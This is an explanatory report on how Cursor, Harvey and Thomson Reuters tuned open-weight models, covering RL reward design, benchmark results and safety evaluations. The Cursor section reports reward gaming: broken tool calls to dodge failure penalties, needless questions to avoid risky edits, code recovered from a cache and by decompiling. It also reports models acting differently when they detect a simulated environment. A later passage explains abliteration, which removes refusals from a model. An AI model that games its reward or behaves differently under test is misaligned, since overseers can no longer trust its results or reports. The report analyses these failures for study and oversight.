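Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many small subnetworks and uses a few of them for each token.

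### Continued pretraining, then RL in a copy of the product

Cursor first trained the model on a large collection of text, most of it code. Most of this training used passages of up to 32,000 tokens. A shorter stage used passages of up to 256,000 tokens, and a brief round of SFT on coding tasks followed. To check that this training was worthwhile, the team gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of it, then put each through the same RL. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards in RL.

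For RL, Cursor built a copy of its own product. Each attempt at a task ran in a separate virtual machine with the same tools users have, connected to a duplicate of Cursor's servers. A filter controlled internet access to limit effects on the outside world. The copy had to be realistic because, according to Cassano, the model can sometimes detect that an environment is simulated, and then behaves differently.

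As in the retailer's broken-parcel example, each attempt counts by how far its score is from its group's average. Cursor made two changes to GRPO, a widely used formula of this kind. It removed an adjustment for the length of each attempt, because that adjustment introduces a bias related to length. GRPO also divides each attempt's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and Cursor leaves that division out:

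$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},\qquad A_i^{\text{Cursor}}=r_i-\bar r$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\bar r$ the group's average, $s$ the standard deviation, and $A_i$ how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt. Suppose seven of eight attempts score 1, and the eighth is also correct but slightly wordy and scores 0.98. GRPO gives the eighth attempt −2.65, the same as if it had failed completely and scored 0. Cursor's version gives −0.0175 for the wordy answer and −0.875 for the failure. The team also rejected the formula that many open-source tools use to estimate how far a model has drifted, because the estimates become erratic when the drift is large. A company that trains with a toolkit's defaults is unlikely to notice any of these problems.

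Cursor subtracts a penalty for effort from the score:

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

The effort $x$ combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, while $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k=1$ and $q=2$, values chosen here for simplicity, the penalty is $x/(1+x)$. The first unit of effort adds 0.5 to the penalty, and the tenth adds less than 0.01. The model therefore learns to finish easy jobs quickly and keep working on hard ones. But rereading a file before changing it also counts as effort, so on an easy job the penalty discourages such caution unless the rest of the reward offsets it.

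When a session grows too long for Composer 2 to read at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The task's final score also counts as the summary's score, so training favours summaries that preserve what the later steps need. If a summary dropped a user's instruction to leave the billing folder alone, the score would fall only if the grader checked whether the instruction was followed.

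### Whose data, and whose sessions

Cursor publishes little about the text it used for continued pretraining. Cassano mentions code and web data and calls the amount "almost sort of pre-training scale", but the technical report gives neither the amount nor the sources. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* also lists the additional training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. Cassano also says that public GitHub repositories can serve as practice environments, and that Cursor does not buy environments from specialist vendors.

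Cursor openly trains on customers' sessions in one part of its process, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs its tests and releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

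It is less clear whether customers' code also went into continued pretraining. When the Sequoia interviewer suggested that Cursor's position gave it enough coding data to train at that scale, Cassano answered "Yeah" without specifying the data. He declined to describe the reward signal. Jackson and colleagues do not explain which users' sessions are included or how consent and privacy settings apply, though Cursor's terms of service may.

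An ordinary firm probably has too little data to copy this cycle. The retailer's 5,000 conversations, cut to 1,024 tokens each, contain at most about five million tokens, and Cursor collects hundreds of times as many for a single update.

### What Composer 2.5 changed

Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. To make a task, an agent removes a feature from a working program. The model then has to rebuild the feature, and the program's existing tests show whether it works.

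The second change addresses a weakness of scoring a whole session at once. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, then makes hundreds of good calls and finishes the job, the mistake barely affects the score. Cursor now inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for that turn. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

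Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, compared with 61.7% for Composer 2. It ranked third at its release in an independent ranking of coding agents by the firm Artificial Analysis.

Cursor has also published its share of the total computation behind each model. Robinson said that about a quarter of the computation for Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* gives the company's share as 85%. If the starting model took 100 units of computation in both cases, Cursor added about 300 units for Composer 2 and 567 for Composer 2.5. Outsiders can't check these percentages because Cursor hasn't published the amounts behind them or explained whether they include running the model during RL, even though a ratio of this kind has legal consequences in the European Union.

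### Every evaluation in the technical report

| Evaluation | What it measures | Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three selection tests | Suitability as a starting model | Not applicable | See above |
| Loss on Cursor's own code | Progress in continued pretraining | Fell steadily | Not given |
| Held-out tasks | Average and best results during RL | Both rose | Not given |
| CursorBench | Tasks from Cursor's engineers, with cost and speed | 61.3% | 36.0% |
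| SWE-bench Multilingual | Fixing problems in public projects | 73.7% | 65.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work at the command line | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Intent | Handling ambiguous requests | No score | No score |
| Instruction following | Obeying prompts and rules | No score | No score |
| Eager editing | Leaving files alone when asked a question | No score | No score |
| Code quality | Quality of code and comments | No score | No score |
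| Interruption | Response to a user who breaks in | No score | No score |

The Kimi scores in the last column come from Cursor's own tests. Moonshot reports higher scores on the two public benchmarks, 73.0% and 50.8%. Measured against Moonshot's figures, Cursor's gain on SWE-bench Multilingual would be less than a percentage point.

None of these evaluations tests whether the model complies with harmful requests, writes insecure code, takes destructive actions or games the reward. The eager-editing test comes closest to covering destructive actions, but a model could pass it and still delete a database when asked to tidy a project. The code-quality test might catch some security flaws, but the report does not mention security among the test's aims. OpenAI's safety filters declined eight Terminal-Bench tasks across two of its models, and Cursor scored each refusal as zero.

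Cursor may have done safety tests that it did not report. Jackson and colleagues mention that several sets of tests are run before each release, but they name only CursorBench. A technical report for other researchers may also omit work that a company does for its customers. But Cursor ran Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 on the same tasks with the same tools, so it already had most of what it needed to compare their safety. Since Cursor can release a new version every five hours, the comparison would have to be automated.

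Cursor's blog posts show that the company looks for reward gaming, although its technical report contains no test for it. At one stage, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor changed the reward in both cases. During training, Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's details from a leftover cache file, and in another task it decompiled a program to reconstruct missing code. Monitoring tools caught both. Cursor gives these as examples and doesn't say how often such behavior occurred or how many instances the tools missed.

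Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with when real users supply the feedback, because people trying to get work done will complain. That is plausible for broken tool calls and needless questions, but much less so for a security hole, which a programmer may not notice for months. Until then, the edit stays in the codebase and counts as a success by the measure Cursor used in its trial.

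### Who owns Cursor now

SpaceX, which had merged with the AI developer xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in stock (Fortune, 2026). Cursor announced the completed sale on 14 August. The product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). SpaceX already used that name for its own coding tool, so the change put both products under one brand (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026).

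Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, whose AI division builds leading models, so it no longer counts as a non-frontier firm. tbreak reports that the division's Grok 4.6 matched one of OpenAI's leading models of the time on a general index of ability. Cursor and the division have been training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total computation.

Cursor was still a downstream company when it made Composer 2, but hardly an ordinary one like the retailer, which has one engineer and a rented machine. The technical report lists 54 contributors, and Cassano speaks of tens of thousands of specialised chips, compared with millions at the largest laboratories.

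## Harvey: a legal model built on Kimi K3

Harvey sells AI software to law firms and company legal departments. In August 2026 it announced Tenet, a model for long legal assignments. Harvey built Tenet on Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released the month before. Unlike Cursor, Harvey named the starting model at launch. It calls Tenet a research preview.

Few downstream companies have as much money as Harvey. Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, calculates that Harvey has raised more than $1.5 billion since 2022, and reports over 3,000 customers and $400 million in annual recurring revenue. But Harvey still paid outside suppliers for much of the work on Tenet, as most companies that tune models seem to do.

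### Invented cases instead of client files

Lawyers have a strict duty to keep their firms' files confidential, even though those files would be the obvious training data. Harvey says it used no customer data in any of this training. It combined public legal data, synthetic data and material from human experts. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, lawyers on Harvey's staff and others hired through the data suppliers Mercor and Snorkel invented disputes and case files, then graded how well models reasoned through them.

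For RL, Harvey used about 1,750 practice tasks. Each contains a request of around 50 words, like one a partner might send a junior lawyer, and a folder of documents from a fictional client matter (a case or deal). The folder mixes important and marginal documents, and the facts behind one legal issue may be spread across several of them. Each task also has a grading list, or rubric, that the model doesn't see.

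Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes a public task in the same format. The model receives contracts from a company that is about to be sold and must report which ones have change-of-control clauses, which may let a supplier end its contract after the sale. The grading list might require the report to identify the supply contract, cite the right clause, rate the risk as high and recommend asking for the supplier's consent. Each item is graded pass or fail. The average list has 50 items, and the longest have hundreds.

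### One training step

Each update to the model uses eight attempts at each of eight tasks. Each attempt runs in its own closed workspace, where the model searches the folder, reads documents and drafts its work. An attempt can take more than 1,000 turns. Once the model has saved its documents, another open-weight model, Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6, checks them against the list. With 50 items per attempt, one update needs about 3,200 verdicts, which is why Harvey uses a model instead of lawyers to grade the work. Harvey tried several judges and found that K2.6 offered the best mix of quality and efficiency.

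Harvey describes the reward in words and doesn't publish the weights. This formula fits the description:

$$R = w_1\frac{c}{n} + w_2\frac{s}{m} + b\,[c=n]$$

An attempt passes $c$ of the $n$ items and solves $s$ of the $m$ underlying legal issues. The bonus $b$ counts only if every item passes. Suppose a list has 50 items, ten for each of five issues, and an issue counts as solved when all ten of its items pass. With invented weights of 0.5 and 0.4 and a bonus of 0.1, eight attempts might score as follows:

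| Attempt | Items passed | Issues solved | Reward | Standing in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 1.00 | +2.04 |
| 2 | 48 | 4 | 0.80 | +0.68 |
| 3 | 48 | 3 | 0.72 | +0.14 |
| 4 | 47 | 3 | 0.71 | +0.07 |
| 5 | 46 | 3 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 6 | 45 | 2 | 0.61 | −0.61 |
| 7 | 43 | 2 | 0.59 | −0.75 |
| 8 | 39 | 1 | 0.47 | −1.56 |

Attempts 2 and 3 passed the same number of items, but attempt 2 earned a higher reward because both its misses were in one issue. The last column is the reward minus the group's average of 0.70, divided by the standard deviation of 0.147. Attempt 5 passed 46 items but has no effect on the model because its reward was average for the group.

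Cursor dropped that division because it exaggerates the differences between nearly equal attempts. Harvey keeps a version of it, but has the judge regrade near-tied groups so that one mistaken grade has less effect. A small extra term favours shorter documents.

Because attempts take so long, the model has often changed by the time one is ready for use. Harvey's training method, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), corrects for this with a ratio, averaged over the length of the attempt:

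$$\rho_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

The numerator is the current model's probability of producing attempt $y_i$, and the denominator is the same probability under the version that produced it. Suppose the log-probability of a 100,000-token attempt has risen by 1,000. The ratio would be $e^{1000}$ without the averaging, which is too large to be useful, but the averaging reduces it to $e^{0.01}$, or about 1.01. Harvey also limits how far the ratio can rise or fall.

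The update changes only a LoRA adapter of rank 64. The adapter covers all the main matrices, including roughly 500,000 in the model's expert subnetworks, whereas the retailer's default run covered two kinds of matrix per layer. The copies of the model that are attempting tasks load the new version without restarting. Harvey ran 150 updates per epoch, and the whole job used about 150 NVIDIA B300 chips for two months.

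### What the grading list leaves out

A memo could pass all 50 items and still cite a court ruling that doesn't exist, because a list covers only what its writer thought to include. Harvey's own studies found that hallucinations, meaning invented or false statements, strongly influence which work lawyers prefer. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a later test built with Harvey, therefore gives no credit for work with a material hallucination, however many items the work passes.

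The results show that the lists had missed large differences in how often models hallucinate. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passed 96.0% of the items and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest setting, passed 93.8%, so the Meta model would look slightly better if graded on the list alone. But it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task, compared with 0.06 for the OpenAI model.

Harvey describes no such check in Tenet's reward, and Kimi K3's tendency to hallucinate made it a risky starting point. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured K3's hallucination rate at 51% on a test of factual recall, up from 39% for K2.6, although K3 also answered more questions correctly. Tenet's tasks supply the documents, which probably reduces hallucination but can't eliminate it.

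The fraction $c/n$ also gives a formatting item the same weight as a missed deadline, and only the term for whole issues corrects for this. Every request in the training set comes from a partner who wants the work done. Harvey describes no task in which the model should object, for instance to a partner's request for a backdated contract.

The retailer could use grading lists without doing any RL. Six items for a returns question would be enough to compare two versions of its chatbot, as long as some are prohibitions, such as "promises nothing the policy doesn't allow".

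### Three scores: 19.7%, 10.8% and 26.7%

Harvey's main test is its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas. The main measure is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which a model passes every item. Fireworks AI, the hosting company that also worked with Cursor, reports that Tenet scored 19.7% on the 120 tasks Harvey keeps private for testing (about 24 tasks), compared with 10.8% (about 13) for the unmodified Kimi K3. Tenet cost slightly more per task, at $5.92 compared with $5.62.

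A small improvement in the per-item pass rate can almost double the all-pass rate. Kimi K3 passed 93.5% of items in *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a version of the test by the evaluation company Vals AI. If a model passed each of 50 items independently with that probability, it would complete $0.935^{50}$, or 3.5%, of tasks perfectly. At 94.8% per item, it would complete 6.9%. Real failures cluster in the harder tasks, so actual all-pass rates are higher, but they are still very sensitive to small changes in the per-item rate. The strict standard makes sense for legal work, where one missed clause can ruin a deal.

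That sensitivity also helps explain why the same unmodified model has such different scores. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 for Legal Work* (2026) cites an all-pass rate of 26.7% from Artificial Analysis, well above Tenet's own score. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* gives a fourth figure.

| Who tested Kimi K3 | All-pass rate | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, earlier version | 10.8% | Harvey's software and grading; the baseline Harvey used |
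| Vals AI, October 2026 | 12.9% | As above, with corrected tasks and software |
| Mercor | 14.9% | Its own run |
| Artificial Analysis | 26.7% | Its own software, simpler prompts, one judge |

Artificial Analysis left out Harvey's document-writing tools and required exact file names, which should make the test harder, if anything. It also let a model summarise its work when it filled its context window, whereas Harvey's original software ended the attempt. That can't explain the whole difference, because Kimi K3 gained only two points when Vals AI made the same change in October. The choice of judge is a more likely cause. Artificial Analysis used only Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Vals AI averaged the verdicts of GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a judge that is slightly more lenient on each of 50 items will pass many more tasks. Nobody has published a test that changes one factor at a time.

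Tenet might also score higher under the set-up that gave 26.7%, so that score doesn't show that tuning made Kimi K3 worse. The 8.9-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of tuning either, because Harvey ran Tenet itself, with an added tool for declaring a task finished, but took the baseline from Vals AI. By McNemar's test, a net gain of 11 tasks in 120 would be significant unless more than about 30 tasks had changed result, but this is only a rough guide because the two set-ups differ.

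For another test, APEX Agents, Harvey published enough to separate the effect of the training from that of its software. Fireworks AI reports that the score rose from 58.8% to 74.0%. Harvey reports in an appendix that the unmodified Kimi K3 scored 67.5% when run in Harvey's software. So 8.7 of the 15.2 points came from the software and 6.5 from the training.

### Every benchmark Harvey published

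| Benchmark | What it covers | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB | Long assignments in 24 practice areas | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts | Drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents | Corporate lawyers' tasks in a simulated office | 58.8%, or 67.5% in Harvey's software | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench | Contract negotiation over several turns | 49.3% | 55.5% |
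| APEX | Work of an associate at a large law firm | Similar | Similar |
| PRBench, hard questions | Professional reasoning in law and finance | 36.0% | 36.8% |
| LegalBench | Six types of legal reasoning | Similar | Similar |
| CUAD | Finding 41 kinds of clause in 510 contracts | Similar | Similar |
| MAUD | 92 questions about merger agreements | Similar | Similar |

The LAB Contracts test has 50 tasks, so the two-point gain that put Tenet in first place amounts to one task. The results on Redline Bench are more persuasive, because neither that benchmark nor its software was used in training.

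The last five rows show the regression tests, whose outcome Fireworks AI describes as "minimal regression", a phrase that applies to legal knowledge. None of the nine benchmarks is designed to test confidentiality, compliance with harmful requests or political bias. Two of them partly test for invented citations. LAB's lists include items on citations, and CUAD lowers the score of a model that returns the wrong passages from a contract, but neither would reliably catch a fictitious court ruling in an otherwise good memo.

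Harvey could easily add a confidentiality test, because its tasks already consist of folders of documents. It could put a letter from another client's matter in a folder and check whether the model quotes it. A test for hidden instructions would matter too, because the other side supplies many of the documents in litigation.

### Privileged work on Chinese weights

Legal privilege lets clients keep their communications with lawyers secret, even from a court. The Next Web asked who a law firm's counterparty is when privileged work runs on a model from Beijing. In early 2025, the US firm Fox Rothschild had already barred its more than 900 lawyers from using DeepSeek, another Chinese model, according to Above the Law. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' information on servers in China. JD Supra's *What DeepSeek Can Teach Legal Teams About Creating Stronger GenAI Policies*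 discusses this risk.

A downloaded open-weight model doesn't send documents to its developer, so confidentiality depends on who runs it and where. Harvey's announcement didn't address the model's Chinese origin or explain where Tenet would run for customers. The data company Snowflake added Chinese models to its platform the same week. Its head of security, quoted in Semafor's *Momentum builds for Chinese models* (2026), said there was less concern about privacy or Beijing's influence because Snowflake hosted the models itself and had put guardrails on them. Snowflake uses them for data processing that is "fairly objective".

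Legal advice is often less objective than that. A client might ask about US sanctions on a Chinese company, or about a ban on importing goods from Xinjiang. Harvey could test for slanted advice by giving Tenet the same hypothetical matter twice, changing only the country. Without such a result, law firms have no public evidence of whether Tenet's advice is slanted.

Semafor took the launch as a sign that even US lawyers were comfortable with Chinese AI. Chen (2026), in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*, drew a similar conclusion for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, and Fortune (2026) grouped Harvey with Thomson Reuters, which had just announced a model built on Qwen. All three were writing about vendors' decisions, which don't show whether law firms will accept Tenet. That question may not have come up much yet, because Harvey says it is still working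 to bring this research into production. In September it was using GPT-6 Astra for drafting, according to OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Harvey sends each task to whichever model suits it, so a cautious client would have to ask which one handled its file.

US politics is another risk. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says that national security officials are alarmed by Kimi K3's coding skills and lack of guardrails, and that Washington is weighing restrictions on Chinese models. If those models were banned, Harvey could reuse its tasks and grading lists with another starting model, but it would lose the adapter, which fits only Kimi K3.

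Willison quotes a clause in the Kimi K3 licence that requires any "Model as a Service" business with revenue above $20 million over 12 months to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. Harvey's revenue is well above that threshold, but it is less clear that legal software counts as a model service. Neither company has published an agreement.

### Who did what

| Organisation | Part in the work |
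|---|---|
| Moonshot | Made Kimi K3 and the judge, K2.6 |
| Harvey | Designed the tasks, ran most of the tests and built the surrounding product |
| Mercor | Supplied expert data and helped correct the synthetic data |
| Snorkel | Supplied lawyers to write and grade mock cases |
| Fireworks | Provided the training platform and ran the model during RL |
| Baseten, Applied Compute, Engram | Each tuned a separate specialist model with Harvey |

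Harvey also thanks NVIDIA but doesn't specify its part in Tenet. Mercor supplied training data and also owns APEX and APEX Agents, two of the tests used to evaluate Tenet. For APEX, Mercor ran Tenet itself and kept the tasks secret from Harvey, which is a reasonable safeguard.

The specialist models all started from Chinese weights as well. Baseten started from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and raised the share of items passed in reviews of company acquisitions from 46.1% to 60.1%. Applied Compute tuned the same model to extract data from thousands of documents. The tuned model's citations scored 12.1 points higher than those of the strongest alternative, at about a tenth of the cost.

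Engram's model raises the hardest confidentiality question. Engram trained a Qwen model to absorb a law firm's past work into its weights, so that it wouldn't have to search the files for every query. The experiment used about 100 million tokens of invented matters. A model trained on real matters might use what it had learned from one client's files while working for that client's competitor. A document search can check a lawyer's permissions before it opens a file, but nobody can restrict access to part of a model's weights in the same way. Harvey wants law firms to build specialised models of their own, so the problem may soon arise in practice.

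None of these companies has described testing Tenet's refusals or its handling of confidential material, and each could reasonably have assumed that another company was responsible for it. The same thing could happen to the retailer if it hired an agency that rented a hosting company's machines. The retailer could prevent this by requiring the before-and-after safety check in the agency's contract and asking for the results along with the adapter.

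## Thomson Reuters: a professional model built on Qwen

Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw, the Reuters news agency and a large tax and accounting business. In August 2026 it launched Thomson, a model for legal, tax and news work. The company did not name the starting model in its press release, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*, but chief technology officer Joel Hron told Business Insider that it came from Alibaba's Qwen family. The company's technical report also names the starting model. Unlike Cursor's and Harvey's accounts, the report includes safety scores for the starting model, an intermediate version and the finished model.

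*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes two sizes of the model. Thomson-Large starts from a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, and Thomson-Small from a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion. Only the small model's weights are public. Lorica reports that Thomson mainly reviews large sets of contracts and handles 5–10% of the model work in CoCounsel, the company's AI assistant for professionals. Commercial models and some smaller ones do the rest.

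### What the programme cost

The final training run for Thomson-Large took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The team had at most three dozen engineers and scientists and used at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips. It went from its first experiments with Qwen3.5 to the finished models in three months. But the whole programme, including staff, legal experts, suppliers and experiments, cost about $40 million over roughly two years, about 90 times as much as the final run.

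The next table breaks down the computing for Thomson-Large by stage. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. The price of about $5.12 per GPU-hour is $450,000 divided by the final run's 87,842 GPU-hours.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Re-alignment to a written set of values | 210 | $1,100 |
| Continued pretraining | 36,300 | $186,000 |
| Preference tuning, two rounds | 1,000 | $5,000 |
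| RL, two rounds, including the judge models | 50,500 | $259,000 |

The first row may understate the cost of re-alignment, because the team ran 201 trials to find good settings. If the published figure covers only one trial, the full search would have cost about $22,000.

### Why simple LoRA tuning fell short

Thomson Reuters began with commercial models and simple LoRA tuning. Hron told Lorica that the tuned models improved at their target tasks but got worse at others. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) cites research in which the main ability that models lost was following instructions. That is a serious problem in legal work, where an answer may have to keep to one jurisdiction, a house style and a client's standing preferences.

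The team tried LoRA again for continued pretraining, along with lower learning rates and shorter training. Each protected general skills, but the model learned correspondingly less about the law. After the later training stages, none of these models did better than one that had skipped continued pretraining. The company therefore updated all the weights and used other methods to protect existing skills.

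Thomson Reuters also dropped SFT as a separate stage. Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Publications* summarises a study of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in law and medicine. SFT changed the models' general behaviour most, while preference tuning changed it less and sometimes restored lost skills. This is a concern for the retailer, whose planned run on 5,000 support conversations uses only SFT.

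### The values and their authors

The first stage produced models called Snowdon, which Thomson Reuters developed with Imperial College London through their joint research laboratory. A starting model comes with its original developer's choices about what to refuse and how to describe political disputes. Thomson Reuters owns a news agency, so it has an obvious reason to change those choices.

The new standard is the Public AI Constitution, a set of values based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It requires a model to be safe, ethical, impartial, compliant with relevant guidelines and helpful, and gives priority to safety and ethics. Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach that could broaden access to sovereign AI* credits it to experts from several countries. Anyone may use and modify the constitution, and the project invites public comment,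 but at least six of its 14 named authors also worked on Thomson, the model it is used to judge.

### Editing the weights, then teaching by contrast

The researchers began by changing the weights directly. They wrote two sets of prompts, one that triggered the unwanted behaviour and one that didn't, and recorded the model's internal activations just before it began each answer. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, $v$, associated with the behaviour. They then weakened that direction in selected weight matrices:

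$$W' = W + b\,v^{\top}W,\qquad v^{\top}b=-\lambda$$

Here $W$ is a weight matrix, $v$ has length 1, and $\lambda$ is the share of the signal to remove. The vector $b$ determines where the correction goes. The simplest choice is $b=-\lambda v$. Its best-known use is removing refusals from a model, which is called abliteration.

Many other choices of $b$ remove exactly the same share, so the researchers picked one that should disturb the model less. They estimated how sensitive the model's predictions are to each output number $i$ of the matrix, and called this $h_i$ after a small adjustment. They then put more of the correction where sensitivity is low:

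$$b_i=-\lambda\,\frac{v_i/h_i}{\sum_j v_j^2/h_j}$$

Suppose there are two output numbers, with $v=(0.8,\,0.6)$, sensitivities of 4 and 1, and $\lambda=1$. The simple correction is $(-0.8,\,-0.6)$, and the new one is $(-0.38,\,-1.15)$. Both remove the signal completely, but the new one lowers the predicted disturbance, which is the sum of each sensitivity times the square of its correction, from 2.92 to 1.92. In the experiments, the new method reduced unwanted behaviour by the same amount while changing the model's other output 51–80% less.

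Preference tuning then reinforced the edit, using preferred and rejected answers from two sources. In the first, subject experts questioned an early model about ordinary topics and about political, historical and social disputes, then edited or rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. The expert's version became the preferred answer, and the original became the rejected one. In the second, three open models rewrote the starting model's answers, guided by the constitution. A judge model discarded rewrites that were outdated or vague or that refused the question, and the rest became preferred answers.

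The retailer could use the first method by asking its own support staff to correct the chatbot's bad replies.

The team used a modified form of DPO that averages each log-ratio over the tokens in the answer, so that long answers don't count more just because they are long. In the earlier headphones example, the log-ratios were +5 and −5. If each reply had 50 tokens, they would become +0.1 and −0.1. Snowdon's tuning used a $\beta$ of 5 or 10, compared with TRL's default of 0.1. With 50-token replies, a $\beta$ of 5 gives $5\times(0.1+0.1)=1$, the same result as a $\beta$ of 0.1 without averaging. The modified loss also includes an SFT term, which helps stop the preferred answer from becoming less likely.

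### The later training stages

For continued pretraining, the data company DatologyAI helped reduce more than 19 trillion tokens of public and private text to 200 billion. About a third were Thomson Reuters' own documents. Another third were rewrites of those documents, such as a court opinion turned into a lesson with questions and answers. The rest was general text, code and mathematics, used to preserve the model's existing skills in place of Qwen's original training data, which Thomson Reuters did not have.

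The team then merged the trained model with the version from before this stage:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-m)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+m\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

If training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.70 and $m$ is 0.3, the merged weight is 0.56. Strong training followed by merging with a small $m$ worked better than gentle training for both legal and general skills. Merging takes almost no computation, so a small firm could easily try it.

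The first round of preference tuning used public datasets from NVIDIA, including one on safety, partly to restore abilities that earlier stages had weakened. The second round trained the model to prefer searching when doing research. When the original Qwen3.5 model had to begin a research task with search tools available, it answered without searching 81.4% of the time, and a typical answer of this kind cited seven invented web addresses. The first round had already reduced the rate of answering without searching to 14.0%.

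Thomson Reuters used GSPO for RL, as Harvey did, but with a much wider range of rewards. One checks whether the legal authorities in an answer exist, which Harvey's grading lists don't reliably do. Another gives each factual claim 1 if its cited source supports it, 0.1 if it has no citation, and 0.05 if its citation is irrelevant, so adding an irrelevant citation to an uncited claim lowers its score. During this training, the share of claims that Thomson-Small supported with its citations rose from about 47% to 65%.

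Thomson Reuters used the constitution again here. Experts listed contested issues for more than 100 countries, and software generated detailed rules and hostile questions for each. Under the rules on Turkey's withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention, a treaty on violence against women, the model must not refuse to answer because the subject is political, but it also must not call the country "barbaric". One of the hostile questions is a request for help with an argument that calls the country barbaric. People reviewed only some of the generated rules.

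### What the three safety tests measure

The company uses its own test for political neutrality, with a separate protocol from its other safety tests. The laboratory's Perspective Bench shows how such a test can work. It contains questions about geopolitical disputes, and five judge models vote on which way each answer leans. Neutrality scores differ widely even among Chinese models. The unmodified Kimi K3, which Harvey chose for Tenet, scored 33.5, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 91.0.

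Robustness combines two legal tests. In the first, which has 1,616 items, a user tells the model to draft an argument that relies on an overruled case. The model passes if it refuses or explains why the case can't be used. The second consists of 144 legal questions with essential facts missing, such as which state's law applies, and measures how well the model spots the gaps.

Adversarial testing uses 11,167 prompts, including requests for harmful help, attempts to extract private data, and questions that could lead the model to make up facts. Many are disguised versions of other prompts, for example encoded ones. The score is the percentage of acceptable answers.

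| | Qwen3.5 | Snowdon-Large | Thomson-Large | Qwen3.6 | Snowdon-Small | Thomson-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 | 78.5 | 91.5 | 98.5 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 56.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 | 89.2 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| Average | 71.4 | 68.7 | 83.6 | 72.1 | 75.5 | 81.3 |

### How the average hides a loss

Thomson-Large's average is 12.2 points higher than its starting model's, but only because neutrality rose by 45.8 points. Robustness fell by 6.4 points and adversarial testing by 2.5, and the average of those two scores fell from 81.3 to 76.9. The gain in neutrality was so large that the overall average would still have been slightly above Qwen's if the adversarial score had dropped to 57. Training made the large model much more neutral by the company's measure and somewhat less safe by the other two,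 so the higher average doesn't show that the model became safer in general.

The number of bad answers in adversarial testing rose from about 450 to about 740, though the fall in the score looks small because the scores are close to 100. McNemar's test indicates that the change is very unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the many prompts that are variants of one another.

The robustness score averages the results for questions with missing facts and questions with overruled cases, and its fall is smaller than the loss on overruled cases. Chen and colleagues publish separate scores for the missing-facts questions, on which Thomson-Large improved from 52.7 to 57.9. If the two tests count equally, the score for overruled cases must have fallen from about 81 to 63, so the model drafted the improper argument, or otherwise failed, almost twice as often. If every item counts equally,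 the fall is about 7 points. Either way, this is a poor result for a legal publisher, since a lawyer who relies on an overruled case can lose the argument.

The adversarial score also combines very different risks:

| Type of risk | Cases | Qwen3.5 | Snowdon-Large | Thomson-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or unreliable information | 2,700 | 94.7 | 65.2 | 89.8 |
| Professional limits and human oversight | 1,200 | 99.8 | 93.2 | 98.9 |
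| Resistance to manipulated instructions | 1,077 | 99.0 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 1,100 | 99.0 | 92.4 | 99.0 |
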